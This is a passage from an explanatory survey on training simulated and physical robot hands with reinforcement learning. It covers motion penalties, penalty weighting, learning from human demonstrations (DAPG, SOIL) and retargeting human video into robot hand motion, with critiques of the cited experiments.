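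**Joint limits.** The last penalty keeps joints away from their mechanical stops. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) includes code for a simulated walking robot whose reward penalises the number of joints past 99% of their range.

Current rewards often combine several penalties. *WM-Craftnet* (2026) uses a twelve-term reward to train a 22-joint hand to rotate objects. The reward penalises torque, work, large actions and the gap between commanded and actual joint positions, and gently favours natural hand postures. The program also smooths the commands before they reach the motors.

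Engineers need penalty terms for unnatural motion because reinforcement learning tends to exploit rapid back-and-forth commands when they raise the reward, as *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) explains. Filtering the commands can remove the resulting shaking, but it also makes the robot slower to react to disturbances.

### Training with and without the penalties

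*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes a humanoid called HoST that trained with a smoothness term to keep similar observations from producing very different commands. On the physical robot, the full method succeeded in all 20 trials, spread over four settings. Without the smoothness term, it succeeded in 11. The sample is small, but chance alone would very rarely produce a gap that wide.

*Athena-WBC* (2026) removed the smoothness penalties from the reward of a humanoid that tracks recorded body motions. Its success on unfamiliar motions increased, but the average change between commands rose from 0.54 to 1.46 and their jerk rose from 0.49 to 2.01. The paper concludes that optimizing for tracking alone does not produce a controller fit for deployment.

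These numbers may not carry over to hands, because a humanoid that loses its balance falls over, whereas a shaky hand may only drop a ball. *PTLD* (2026) penalises motion and energy in its reward for turning objects, but it describes a penalty for moving the fingers away from their starting pose as crucial, because this keeps them from curling into positions from which they cannot recover. Penalising motion and energy was evidently not enough to guarantee a usable posture.

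Huang and colleagues tested a penalty on a hand directly, both in simulation and on a physical Shadow hand. The task was to press a block with a force of more than 5 newtons, and the hand earned 1 point for succeeding. Without a penalty, it learned quickly but hit the block hard. The researchers then added a penalty for impact, which they defined as the increase m in contact force from one step to the next:

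$$r^f = -\left(1 - \frac{1}{1+e^{2(m-2)}}\right)m$$

The fraction is close to one for small impacts, so they are barely penalised, and close to zero for large ones. A hand that goes from no force to 5 newtons in one step loses about 4.99 points. If it builds up the same force in five steps of 1 newton, it loses about 0.60 in total, which is less than the point it earns.

With only this penalty added, the simulated hand learned to touch nothing at all, and the physical hand also failed to learn the task. An untrained hand's early contacts are often hard, and it loses several points for them but none for staying away from the block. Training therefore teaches it to avoid contact before it might have discovered a gentle press.

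Huang and colleagues solved this with a second reward for curiosity about the penalty. A set of five networks predicted the penalty for each action, and the hand received a bonus when the prediction was wrong, provided the impact was mild. This encouraged light, exploratory touches. The simulated hand learned the task as fast as it had without any penalty, and with much lower impacts. The same method worked best on the physical hand.

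They also explain why a simple cap on motor torque would not be enough. Hammering a nail briefly requires high force, so the cap must allow that force, and the hand may then use just as much during the rest of the movement.

### Choosing the weights

Freitag and colleagues note that a penalty with too high a weight discourages exploration, so the robot never learns the task, while one with too low a weight has no effect. The hand that avoided touching the block is an example of the first problem. Adroit's speed penalty in the hammer task, which is tiny beside the bonus for driving the nail, is an example of the second.

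The range in between can be narrow. In four simulated tasks for robot arms, Freitag and colleagues gave 75% of the weight to the task and 25% to terms for low jerk, low effort and smooth commands. Standard training succeeded 62.1% of the time. When they instead trained on the task reward alone until progress leveled off, then phased in the other terms, success rose to 97.6% with the same final reward.

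This suggests that the order of learning caused much of the trouble. Once a robot knows how to lift a cube, it can find a calmer way to do it, but if it is penalised while still searching for any way to lift the cube, it mostly learns that moving is penalised. Even the two-stage method succeeded somewhat less often at higher penalty weights, so the engineer still has to choose the weight carefully. The experiments used arms, whereas a hand has many more joints that could settle into an odd position during the first stage.

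Lee and colleagues automated the choice with a method called HEPO. They divide the reward into two parts. The task reward J measures only what the engineer ultimately wants, which for the hand tasks is success. The heuristic reward H contains the hints about how to get there, including any penalties on motion. HEPO trains one policy, π_H, on the heuristic reward alone and a second policy, π, on both, under the condition that the second must do at least as well at the task:

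$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) + H(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_H)$$

The second policy maximizes (1 + α)J + H, where α starts at zero and is adjusted during training. When the second policy does worse at the task than the first, α rises, so success counts for more. When the second policy does better, α falls, though never below zero. Each policy collects half of the practice data and learns from all of it, so running two policies requires no extra practice.

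Lee and colleagues tested HEPO on 29 simulated tasks, 22 of which used robot hands. They scaled the scores so that a policy trained on the benchmark's heuristic reward would get about 1, and averaged the middle half of the runs.

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.17 |
| Heuristic reward only | 0.98 |
| Both, with equal fixed weights | 0.84 |
| HEPO | 1.13 |

The task reward alone did poorly, which confirms how much these tasks depend on hints. Adding the task reward with a fixed weight did not help, perhaps because no single weight suits all 29 tasks.

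HEPO also worked better than standard training with clumsier rewards. Twelve graduate students wrote their own heuristic rewards for a simulated arm that opens a cabinet. With these rewards, HEPO scored 0.94 on average and standard training scored 0.44. One student set the penalty on actions to 1, where the benchmark's designers used 7.5. With that reward, HEPO scored 1.68 and standard training scored 0.30. However, two students got a sign wrong and rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet, and neither method learned anything from their rewards.

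HEPO protects success against badly chosen hints, but this addresses only half of the weighting problem. It reduces the relative influence of a motion penalty that interferes with the task, but doesn't increase a penalty that is too small to make the motion calmer. Lee and colleagues give a reward for humanlike walking as an example of a hint that might prevent a robot from finding a faster gait. Their scores measure success, not jerk or effort, so the results don't show whether the hands moved any better.

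### A hammer held by its head

Even if an engineer gets all the weights right, the hand can pick up the hammer by its head and receive only small penalties. This happens when the fingers close slowly, no joint comes near its limit, and the commands change only a little at each step.

The torque penalty would favor holding the hammer with its head in the palm. If the head weighs half a kilogram and the hand holds the handle 25 cm away from it, the wrist has to resist a torque of about 1.2 newton-meters just to keep the hammer level. With the head in the palm, it has to resist almost none. The Adroit nail resists with at most 15 newtons, roughly the weight of a 1.5 kg bag of flour, so a strong enough arm could push it in with the head of the hammer. A steady push also involves less jerk than a swing. If the push took no longer than the swing, a reward with these penalties would rank it above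 swinging the hammer by its handle, as a carpenter does.

A reward term for the distance between the palm and the handle would fix only this mistake. A general term for natural posture might not help, because a hand curled around a hammer's head may look natural on its own. Of the measures described here, only the distance from recorded human motion would reliably penalise this grip, and it requires a recording of a person using a hammer.

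## How do human demonstrations change what the hand learns?

A recording of a person picking up a hammer shows that they take it by the handle, which a list of motion penalties leaves out. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained the simulated Adroit hand again, this time using such recordings, with a method they named demonstration augmented policy gradient (DAPG). The policy first learns to repeat the recorded commands. It then trains by reinforcement learning, with an extra term that pulls it toward the recordings and fades over time.

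Using human demonstrations, the hand learned all four tasks from sparse rewards with far less practice than it had needed with shaped rewards, and the researchers judged its movements human-like. Later work mostly supports both results, but flaws in the original comparison limit what it can prove about the motion.

### Recording the demonstrations

A teacher can guide a robot arm through a task by hand, but this is impractical for a robot hand with 24 joints, so Rajeswaran and colleagues used virtual reality. The demonstrator wore a CyberGlove III to measure how the fingers bent, a tracker to locate the base of the hand, and a headset to view the simulated scene in 3D. The simulated hand followed the demonstrator's hand, and the software logged the joint angles, object positions and commands.

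They collected 25 successful demonstrations per task, varying the layout each time. The software also added random noise of up to 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) to the actuators at every step. The noise pushes the hand slightly off course, so the data cover situations that a perfect performance would not. A policy needs these examples because it will drift off course on its own.

Whether a demonstration counts as successful depends on the time allowed. *MoDem* (2022), a method that learns from camera images and only five demonstrations per task, uses looser success conditions for the door and hammer tasks. The paper explains that fewer than five of the human demonstrations met the strict conditions within the length of an episode. The people evidently worked slowly, but the trained policies did not have to copy their pace.

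### Learning to repeat the commands

The first stage of DAPG is behavior cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning. It adjusts the policy's weights θ to make the recorded commands as probable as possible:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{(s,a)\in D}\ln \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

D is the set of recorded pairs of a state s and a command a. The policy draws each joint's command from a bell curve, so the log-probability of a recorded command falls with the square of its distance from the curve's center. Suppose the person's command to one finger joint was 0.4, while the policy's curve centers on 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The gap lowers the log-probability by 0.3² / (2 × 0.2²), or about 1.1. If training moves the center to 0.3, the gap lowers it by only about 0.1.

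This sum contains a term for every joint at every recorded step, including the joints of fingers that do nothing useful. The relocate reward doesn't penalize a raised middle finger, but this sum does if the demonstrators kept theirs curled.

The cloned policies still usually failed at the task. A small error takes the hand into a state that the recordings don't cover, where the policy's next command is a little worse, and the errors build up. In the hammer task, the cloned policy could often pick up the hammer but rarely swung it close to the nail.

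Arunachalam, Silwal and colleagues (2022) ran into the same problem in *Dexterous Imitation Made Easy*. They recorded people who steered an Allegro hand by moving their own hand in front of a single camera. Behavior cloning failed on all three tasks in simulation, and on the physical hand it failed all ten trials of each task.

### The fading pull toward the recordings

In the second stage, the hand practices, and the program estimates an advantage A for each command the hand tries. The advantage is the expected return after that command minus the average expected return from the same state. For example, if the expected return from a state is 20 on average but 26 after a particular command, that command has an advantage of 6.

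Ordinary policy gradient makes commands with high advantages more likely. DAPG adds the demonstrations as a second sum:

$$g_{\text{aug}} = \sum_{(s,a)\in P}\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,A(s,a) + \sum_{(s,a)\in D}\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,w_k$$

$$w_k = 0.1\times 0.95^{\,k}\times\max_{(s,a)\in P}A(s,a)$$

P is the latest batch of practice, k counts the rounds of training, and ∇ ln π is the change in the policy's parameters that makes a command more likely. The natural policy gradient update uses g_aug instead of g. The method is plain reinforcement learning when the weight w is zero and behavior cloning when w is a very large constant.

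Ideally, each recorded command would be weighted by its own advantage. Estimating that would take extra practice runs, so Rajeswaran and colleagues treated every recorded command as if its advantage were a set fraction of the largest advantage in the batch. Doubling the reward then doubles both sums, which keeps them in proportion.

The factor 0.95^k makes the pull toward the demonstrations fade during training. The person's commands are at least as good as the policy's early on, but copying them would hold the policy back once it has caught up. The table shows the weight before it is multiplied by the largest advantage.

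| Round k | 0.1 × 0.95^k | Share of starting weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 100% |
| 30 | 0.021 | 21% |
| 50 | 0.008 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.0006 | 0.6% |

Radosavovic and colleagues later tested the fading on the ball task with a closely related method. The hand did considerably better when the imitation term faded to zero than when it stayed constant. They concluded that demonstrations help during early exploration and begin to hurt once the policy starts to surpass them.

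### Why the human style lasts

When the ball task reaches 90% success, at round 52, the imitation weight is down to 7% of its starting value, and it soon becomes negligible. Yet the trained hand still moves like a human one. The most likely explanation is that the human style survives largely because of where learning started. Rajeswaran and colleagues did not test this explanation, which is inferred from the formula.

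Each update changes the policy only a little, and the task reward does not favor one working grip over another, so a hand that already succeeds with curled fingers will probably keep using them. If training starts from random commands instead, the hand may never come near that grip, and it keeps the first one that works.

Arunachalam and colleagues ran a relevant experiment, although for a different purpose. They trained a simulated Allegro hand to flip a block, spin a knob and rotate a cube on its palm, with ten demonstrations per task. Some policies learned by reinforcement learning from a random start. Others started from a cloned policy and then learned by reinforcement learning without an imitation term. The rest used DAPG.

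The policies that started from cloning gave results similar to DAPG's, with or without the imitation term, and moved smoothly. The policies that started at random moved erratically. On the knob, they succeeded as often as the DAPG policies, but through "extreme, random movements" of the middle and last fingers. Most of the benefit probably came from starting with cloning, because leaving out the imitation term made little difference.

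In the same experiment, the trained policy kept the general character of human motion but changed the technique. The demonstrators had left the cube on the palm and pushed it with the thumb and last finger, whereas the policy picked it up and turned it between two fingers. The trained policies also moved more smoothly than the demonstrators, whose motions had abrupt starts and stops. The researchers based these observations on watching the motions and did not measure smoothness.

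Cloning alone cannot be the whole explanation for a long task like hammering, because the cloned policy rarely gets as far as the nail. The hand can still learn from the imitation term after it has learned to pick up the hammer properly. "Where learning started" should therefore include the first few dozen rounds, when the imitation term has a strong influence.

A direct test would continue training long after the demonstrations have lost their influence and check whether the motion drifts. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corrective Demonstrations and a Low-Cost Sensor* (Jain, Abbess and colleagues, 2022) trained DAPG on the ball task for 800 rounds, by which point the weight on the demonstrations is less than a billionth of a billionth. It measured success but did not score the motion.

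### How much practice the demonstrations saved

Rajeswaran and colleagues counted the rounds each method needed to reach 90% success. One round is about 6.7 minutes of simulated practice.

| Task | DAPG, sparse reward | Reinforcement learning alone, shaped reward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relocate | 52 rounds (5.8 hours) | 880 rounds (98 hours) | 17 |
| Hammer | 55 rounds (6.1 hours) | 448 rounds (50 hours) | 8 |
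| Door | 42 rounds (4.7 hours) | 146 rounds (16 hours) | 3.5 |
| Pen | 30 rounds (3.3 hours) | 864 rounds (96 hours) | 29 |

The text of the paper does not match these figures in two places. The researchers write that the speedup on the ball task is "almost 30 times", but the figures give about 17. Only the pen comes close to 30, so they may have taken the number from the wrong row. They also write that DAPG trains policies for the tasks in under five hours, although the ball and the hammer both took longer. Neither error changes the main finding, since even the door needed less than a third as much practice with demonstrations.

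They also compared DAPG with DDPGfD, a version of DDPG that adds demonstrations to its stored attempts. DAPG reached high success on every task before DDPGfD showed any progress. This gap may reflect the state of such methods in 2017 more than a basic limit. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2023) also reuses stored data, without a cloning stage or an explicit term to keep the policy near the demonstrations. On a sparse-reward version of the Adroit door task, it scored 2.5 times the best earlier result. Its data included a small set of human demonstrations and a much larger set of attempts by a policy cloned from them.

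### Two flaws in the comparison

The pen task has the largest speedup in the table, but its demonstrations did not come from a person. The virtual reality system gave no sense of touch, which made it hard for people to turn a pen between their fingers. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore trained a policy by reinforcement learning on a well-shaped reward "for many iterations" and used its performances as the demonstrations. The 30 rounds do not include this expert's training. Anyone training a hand for a new task of this kind would have to train such an expert first.

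Later accounts often omit the exception. The 2018 Robohub post, by some of the same researchers, describes 25 human demonstrations from virtual reality for each of the four tasks. Radosavovic and colleagues describe the data the same way.

The exception matters even more for claims about natural motion, because a policy that copies a machine-trained expert can only learn that expert's style. Yet Radosavovic and colleagues reported that the policies trained with demonstrations looked more realistic on all four tasks, including the pen. The expert may have learned to move naturally through long training on a careful reward, or the observers, who knew which policy was which, may have seen what they expected to see. Without ratings from people who did not know, it is impossible to tell.

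The other flaw affects all four tasks. The hand with demonstrations trained on sparse rewards, while the hand without them trained on shaped rewards, so the comparison changed both the demonstrations and the rewards. The sparse rewards probably put DAPG at a disadvantage in speed, because without demonstrations the hand had learned only the pen task from them, and had needed almost a hundred times as many rounds as DAPG.

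The flaw is more serious for the quality of motion. If shaped rewards caused the odd motions, removing them could have improved the hand's movement even without human demonstrations. The ball, hammer and door tasks provide no test of this, because no hand learned them from sparse rewards alone. A hand did learn the pen task that way, but Rajeswaran and colleagues did not describe how it moved.

Later experiments suggest that demonstrations improve the motion even when the reward stays the same. Arunachalam and colleagues gave each simulated task one dense reward, based on the object's distance from its target, and only the policies trained without demonstrations moved erratically. Radosavovic and colleagues probably used the same shaped rewards with and without demonstrations, since their hand learned the ball task without demonstrations, which never happened with sparse rewards in 2017.

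### Robustness and the quality of the recordings

After training with a single ball, the DAPG policy also handled other masses and sizes better than the policy trained on the shaped reward. Rajeswaran and colleagues also trained DAPG on many different balls at once. Reinforcement learning alone had failed at this, but DAPG succeeded and became even more robust. They suggest that the demonstrations pass on the robustness of human strategies. That is plausible for a grip that surrounds the ball with several fingers, but the rewards also differed, which complicates this comparison too.

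The hand was less robust to changes in where the ball started. Jain and colleagues repeated the ball task with the original demonstrations and trained for 100 rounds. The hand succeeded more than 95% of the time when the ball started in the original 30 cm wide area, but only 69% of the time when they widened the area to 50 cm. When the hand practiced in the wider area, it took more than 200 rounds to pass 95%.

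They also tested whether the recordings need expensive equipment by comparing a CyberGlove III, which costs about $13,000, with a $90 LeapMotion sensor, which tracks a hand with two small cameras. The sensor's recordings were noticeably worse. Its readings jittered, it sometimes confused the fingers so that several moved together, and it could not detect the thumb and little finger rolling about their own axes. With 25 demonstrations from each device and 800 rounds of training, the success rates were nearly the same, at 99.0% for the glove and 98.1% for the sensor. But the glove's policy reached that level in about 200 rounds, while the sensor's policy took almost 600. A policy trained without demonstrations made little progress in 800 rounds.

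Poor recordings therefore slow training but don't reduce success, at least on this task. Jain and colleagues did not measure whether they also make the hand's motion less natural. If the human style comes from the starting point, a policy cloned from recordings of jittery fingers that move together might well keep some of those flaws.

The choice of what to demonstrate can matter as much as the number of demonstrations. Jain and colleagues trained a policy on demonstrations from the original area, found starting positions in the wider area where it failed, and recorded people handling those cases. Training with ten original demonstrations and 20 of these corrective ones gave 67% success after 200 rounds, compared with 7% when the 20 extra demonstrations came from random positions in the wider area. The advantage disappeared when only ten of the 30 demonstrations were corrective. The approach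 also requires training two policies, one after the other.

### Learning from motion without the commands

DAPG requires the commands that produced the recorded motion. A simulator can log them, but an ordinary recording of a person contains only positions. Radosavovic and colleagues developed state-only imitation learning (SOIL), which fills in the missing commands.

It relies on a second neural network, the inverse model. This network takes two consecutive states, for example a finger at 20 degrees and then at 25, and predicts the command that caused the change:

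$$a'_t = h_\phi(s_t, s_{t+1}), \qquad L = \lVert a'_t - a_t\rVert^2$$

Here h is the network, φ its weights, and L the error that training reduces. The network learns from the hand's own practice, which provides both the states and the commands. The states consist of the hand's joint angles and speeds, the forces on the joints, and the positions of the objects.

Each round of SOIL runs as follows:

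1. The hand practices with its current policy, and the program stores the results.
2. The inverse model trains on a sample of everything stored so far.
3. The inverse model predicts a command for each step of the demonstrations.
4. The policy updates as in DAPG, with the predicted commands in place of recorded ones. (This version leaves out the factor for the largest advantage.)

The policy and the inverse model have to learn together. Random commands would almost never make the hand grasp a ball, so an inverse model trained on them would not learn about grasping. As the policy improves, it visits more useful states, and training on these states improves the inverse model's predictions.

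Radosavovic and colleagues took the original 25 demonstrations per task and discarded the commands. Their method, SOIL, came close to DAPG on all four tasks. It also did better than two methods that reward the policy for visiting states like those in the demonstrations. One measures the distance from each state to the nearest recorded one, and the other trains a network to distinguish the policy's states from the recorded ones. Both worked reasonably well on the pen task but fell far behind SOIL on the ball task.

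SOIL outperformed DAPG in every test where the learner's hand or object differed from the demonstrator's. The researchers made the simulated hand 16 or 32 times heavier, removed two or three of its fingers, or replaced the ball with a cube or a banana. A heavier hand needs more force to follow the same path, so the original commands no longer produce the original motion. The inverse model learns from the heavy hand itself and finds commands that do. Because the inverse model supplies the commands, SOIL could also learn from videos of people, provided a program can first work out the positions of the hand and the object.

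### Do the Adroit tasks need demonstrations?

In *DexMV* (2021), Qin, Wu and colleagues write that reinforcement learning does about as well without demonstrations as with them on most Adroit tasks, with the ball task as the exception. They cite the SOIL paper for this, and Xiaolong Wang co-wrote both papers.

Radosavovic and colleagues, however, report in the SOIL paper that SOIL outperformed reinforcement learning alone on all four tasks, with the widest gap on the ball. They remark that reinforcement learning alone works "surprisingly well" on the hammer, which supports *DexMV*'s claim for one task out of three. *DexMV* uses the claim to argue that the field needs the harder tasks it introduces, which might explain the generous reading.

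The 2017 figures don't fit either account well. The saving was eightfold on the hammer and smallest on the door, at 3.5 times. The hammer result may be sensitive to details of the reward or the training settings, so the exact size of the gain on a single task doesn't deserve much weight.

The hand can learn to complete the task without demonstrations. Shaped rewards were enough in 2017, and *DrM* (2023) reliably solved Adroit tasks from camera images without demonstrations, which it describes as a first for methods that do not learn a model of the environment. It tracks how many of the network's artificial neurons have become almost inactive and adjusts exploration accordingly.

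Demonstrations help more with harder objects. In *DexMV*, the Adroit hand had to move household objects instead of a ball. DAPG moved a mustard bottle to its target in 93% of trials and a mug in 100%, compared with 6% and 49% for reinforcement learning alone. Neither method succeeded with a box of sugar, which is tall, thin and hard to pick up again once it falls over, but SOIL succeeded in 67% of trials.

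These success rates don't measure how the hand moves, as the door and knob experiments on the Allegro hand showed. An engineer who cares about how it moves therefore has a reason to use demonstrations even on a task the hand could learn without them.

Researchers still combine demonstrations with reinforcement learning. *OGPO* (2026) trains a policy on expert demonstrations of all four Adroit tasks, then improves it with reinforcement learning. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* uses only ten demonstrations per task. *EaDex* (2026), which aims to make demonstrations cheap to collect for different robot hands, also reduces the demonstrations' influence as training proceeds.

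### Tests on physical hands

Zhu and colleagues, several of whom had worked on DAPG, tried the method on their physical three-fingered claw. The claw was simple enough for a teacher to demonstrate each task by moving its fingers by hand. They recorded 20 demonstrations per task, which they described as slow and suboptimal.

| Task | From scratch | DAPG |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a valve by 180 degrees | 7.4 hours | 3.0 hours |
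| Flip a box | 4.1 hours | 1.5 hours |

The times are for reaching ten successes in ten test attempts. On each task, both methods used the same reward, which penalized the remaining angle and added bonuses near the goal, so the demonstrations were the main difference between them. The demonstrations made training about two and a half times as fast, a modest gain compared with the 17-fold and 29-fold speedups on the simulated tasks. Learning to control a nine-joint claw with a dense reward requires less search, which probably explains much of the difference.

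The researchers also found the behaviors "more gentle and legible to humans", which they illustrated with a video. In a separate simulated experiment with the claw, a penalty on speed made motion smoother but slowed learning. Demonstrations both made motion gentler and sped up learning.

The claw is too unlike a human hand to show whether a human grip works on a robot. Qin and colleagues used a four-fingered Allegro hand, which is more like a human hand, though they trained its policies in simulation. They first had to get good demonstrations, which is difficult because a person steering a robot hand with different proportions or fewer fingers has to guess what it will do, and the software takes time to translate each pose. Their program instead used an iPad camera to estimate the shape of the operator's hand and built a simulated copy with 45 joint axes. The copy could use the operator's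 joint angles directly.

To test the idea, 17 people tried to move an object and open a door with each of four simulated hands, five times per combination. The order was random, because people improve with practice.

| Simulated hand | Moved the object to the target | Opened the door |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the operator's hand | 55% | 82% |
| Schunk (five fingers) | 31% | 60% |
| Adroit (five fingers) | 28% | 61% |
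| Allegro (four fingers) | 17% | 41% |

In an hour, an operator could record about 60 successful demonstrations of moving an object with the copied hand, compared with about ten with the Allegro. Qin and colleagues then converted the recordings into motions for the three commercial designs and trained each hand with DAPG on 50 demonstrations per task. In simulation, DAPG had a higher average success rate than reinforcement learning alone in 13 of 15 combinations of hand and task. Both methods had a success rate of zero in one combination, and DAPG's rate was slightly lower for the Allegro on the door task.

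In the journal version of the paper, Qin and colleagues note that performance on the door would drop if they used the converted recordings to train a two-jawed gripper, because a gripper can't wrap around the handle.

On the physical Allegro hand, the difference between the methods became much larger. DAPG, which used all four fingers, had a large advantage with familiar objects and kept it with five objects that neither method had trained on. With those new objects, DAPG succeeded in 67% of attempts and reinforcement learning alone in 19%. The policy received only an object's position and orientation, not its shape, so the grip had to work despite differences in shape.

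The mug task is the clearest case. In simulation, the Allegro turned a mug upright 51% of the time with demonstrations and 34% without. On the physical robot, it succeeded 44% of the time with demonstrations and 4% without. The policy trained without demonstrations had learned to give the mug a quick push, which worked with simulated friction but hardly ever on a real table. The policy trained with demonstrations put a finger inside the mug and rotated the wrist. The simulated figures come from a free-floating hand, whereas the physical hand was mounted on a robot arm, so the two sets of figures are only roughly comparable. DAPG's success on the mug also varied considerably between training runs.

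Nobody in these studies ran DAPG's trial-and-error stage on a physical five-fingered hand. Arunachalam and colleagues also decided against running it on their physical Allegro hand, because it would have taken days of practice and might have damaged the hand. They used the demonstrations without reinforcement learning. At each moment, their program found the recorded states most similar to the current one and repeated what the person had done there. With 30 demonstrations per task, the hand flipped a block in 80% of trials, turned a knob in 60%, and rotated a cube by 90 degrees in all ten trials.

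## How is human motion in video turned into motion for a robot hand?

The demonstrations for DAPG came mostly from people who wore gloves or steered a simulated hand. Ordinary video is much easier to collect, and people can record it without a robot. But a video of someone lifting a mustard bottle contains only pixels, with no joint angles for a robot to copy, no motor commands, and no record of how hard the fingers pressed.

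A program converts the video in stages. It estimates where the human hand and the object were in each frame, finds robot joint angles that reproduce the hand's pose (retargeting), and works out the commands that would produce those angles. The resulting motion rarely works without changes, so reinforcement learning then corrects it.

*DexMV*, by Qin and colleagues, was an early system that covered all of these stages for the simulated five-fingered Adroit hand. Errors from each stage carry over to the next, and later systems differ mainly in where they try to correct them.

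### Finding the hand and the object

Qin and colleagues filmed people inside a cubic frame about 90 cm wide, using two cameras that measure depth as well as color. They could record about 100 demonstrations per hour. They calculated the object's position and orientation with a neural network already trained on the shapes of a standard set of household items, which finds known points on the object and works from those.

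The hand is harder to locate because it bends and the fingers hide one another. The program describes it with MANO, a widely used 3D model of the human hand. The model's settings are the hand's shape β, the rotations θ of 15 finger joints, and the position and orientation r of the hand as a whole. A network makes a first guess, and the program then adjusts the settings to minimize:

$$\lVert \Pi J(\theta,\beta,r) - j^{2d}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert M\cdot(R(\theta,\beta,r) - D)\rVert^2$$

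J gives the 3D positions of the model's joints, Π projects them onto the camera image, and j²ᵈ gives the joint positions the network found in the image. R is the depth the model hand would have at each pixel, D is the measured depth, and M selects the pixels that show the hand. The model hand therefore has to line up with the image and be at the right distance from the camera. A last step smooths out differences between neighboring frames.

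Better pose estimates led to better policies. Averaged over three training runs, the trained hand moved a soup can to its target in 67% of attempts with one camera and no smoothing between frames, and in 93% with two cameras and smoothing. The spread of the one-camera result is consistent with two runs that always succeeded and one that always failed. On a separate dataset with known hand poses, the average error per joint fell from 41.7 to 32.5, presumably in millimeters. Even the lower error is wider than a finger, large enough to place a fingertip inside the can or leave it beside the can without touching.

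### Fitting a robot hand to a human pose

The Adroit hand has five fingers, like a human hand, but its joints are arranged differently and its finger segments have different lengths. If it copied a person's joint angles, its fingertips would end up in the wrong places. Earlier systems for steering robot hands instead placed each fingertip where the person's was relative to the palm.

Qin and colleagues found that matching only fingertip positions loses information about how the fingers bend. Adroit's forefinger has four joints, but the position of its tip has only three coordinates, so many finger shapes put the tip in the same place. Some of those shapes pass through the object.

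They therefore matched ten vectors, five from the palm to the fingertips and five from the palm to the middle segments of the fingers. For each frame t, the program searches for the joint angles q that minimize:

$$\sum_i \lVert v^H_i - v^R_i(q_t)\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert q_t - q_{t-1}\rVert^2, \qquad \alpha = 0.008$$

The vectors with an H belong to the human hand and those with an R to the robot. The second term penalizes sudden changes between frames. If lengths are in meters, turning one joint by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) in one frame adds as much to the total as a fingertip 9 mm out of place. The program also filters rapid changes out of the human vectors beforehand and starts each search from the previous frame's answer.

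### Recovering the commands

DAPG needs the commands as well as the joint angles. The robot's equations of motion give the torque τ at each joint, provided the program knows the joint's angle, speed and acceleration:

$$\tau = f_{\text{inv}}(q, q', q'')$$

The retargeted motion contains only angles, so acceleration has to be calculated from them, which magnifies small errors. At 30 frames per second, an error of 0.01 radians in a single frame creates a false acceleration of 18 radians per second squared. For comparison, a finger moving at 1 radian per second decelerates at only 10 radians per second squared if it stops steadily over a tenth of a second.

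Qin and colleagues fitted a continuous, low-jerk curve to the joint angles and calculated the speeds and accelerations from it. They argued that low jerk would make the robot's motion look more natural, because human hands move with minimum jerk, and that it reduces position errors and motor wear. The claim about human hands goes beyond Flash and Hogan's finding, which was about free arm movements.

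### What the DexMV hands learned

Qin and colleagues trained the hand to move five household objects with DAPG, with SOIL (which ignores the calculated commands), and with reinforcement learning alone. They counted an attempt as a success if the object ended up near the target, in any orientation.

| Object | Reinforcement learning alone | DAPG | SOIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustard bottle | 6% | 93% | 33% |
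| Sugar box | 0% | 0% | 67% |
| Tomato soup can | 67% | 100% | 98% |
| Large clamp | 51% | 100% | 89% |
| Mug | 49% | 100% | 71% |

Each figure averages three training runs. The spread of both 67% results is consistent with two perfect runs and one complete failure, so small differences in the table mean little, but the large ones are convincing. The benefit also extended to unfamiliar objects. Policies trained to move the soup can succeeded with other cans in 84% of attempts with DAPG and 16% without demonstrations.

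The hand also had to pour particles from a mug into a container. With DAPG, 27.2% of the particles landed in the container, compared with 1.3% for reinforcement learning alone. In a third task, the hand had to put a banana into a mug. On average, 31% of the banana's volume ended up inside the mug with DAPG, compared with 3% for reinforcement learning alone.

The researchers then removed the smoothness term from the retargeting formula and retrained SOIL on the soup can. Performance dropped sharply, although they show this only as a learning curve, without stating numbers. Matching fingertips alone also produced worse results than matching all ten vectors.

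All of these results measure success. Qin and colleagues wrote that hands trained only by reinforcement learning adopt unnatural behavior, but they collected no ratings of their own robot hands and did not measure the jerk of the trained policies. Their experiments show that training on jerky demonstrations works poorly, but not whether training on smooth ones makes a robot hand move like a person's.

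### Hands that look right and hold nothing

Every vector in the *DexMV* formula runs from the palm to another part of the hand, so the score is the same whether the hand holds a mug, closes beside it, or has fingers passing through the side of the mug.

In *DexMachina*, Mandi, Hou and colleagues (2025) replayed retargeted motions on pairs of simulated hands, with objects that have moving parts, such as a waffle iron. The hands' movements appeared to match the person's well, but the hands never did more than lift an object slightly. Similarly, in 56% of the simulation failures reported by *Dexify* (2026), a more recent retargeting system, the object was more than 10 cm from its recorded path on average, while only 7% were failures of the hand's motion alone. *Gen2Dex* (2026) explains that newer methods therefore try to preserve the contacts between hand and object as well as the hand's pose.

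DexMachina deals with the problem during training by using virtual springs in the simulator. At first, the springs pull the object along its recorded path while the hands practice the person's movements around it. When the rewards are high enough, the program weakens the springs, and the hands gradually have to move the object themselves. Without the springs, hands that must lift a box and then open its lid in mid-air usually drop the box early on and never practice opening the lid.

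The reward mainly favors keeping the object on its path, with much smaller weights for copying the person's motion and contacts. A hand can therefore learn a different technique from the person's if it works better. A pair of XHands closed a notebook as the demonstrator had, holding it up with the left hand and closing it with the right. The Inspire hands, which are smaller and have fewer driven joints, worked together both to steady the notebook and to close the cover. Mandi and colleagues, who ran all of these tests in simulation, noticed that the hands with fewer driven joints look more like human hands but learned less human-like strategies.

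### Putting the object into the retargeting

*A Minimalist Retargeting-Guided Reinforcement Learning Recipe for Dexterous Manipulation* (Feng, Leung and colleagues, 2026) introduces REGRIND, a method that learns from a single recording of a person using a tool and accounts for the object at an earlier stage. Retargeting a scissors motion by matching only the hand made the robot's fingers sink into the handles. A simulation that starts from such a pose can become unstable.

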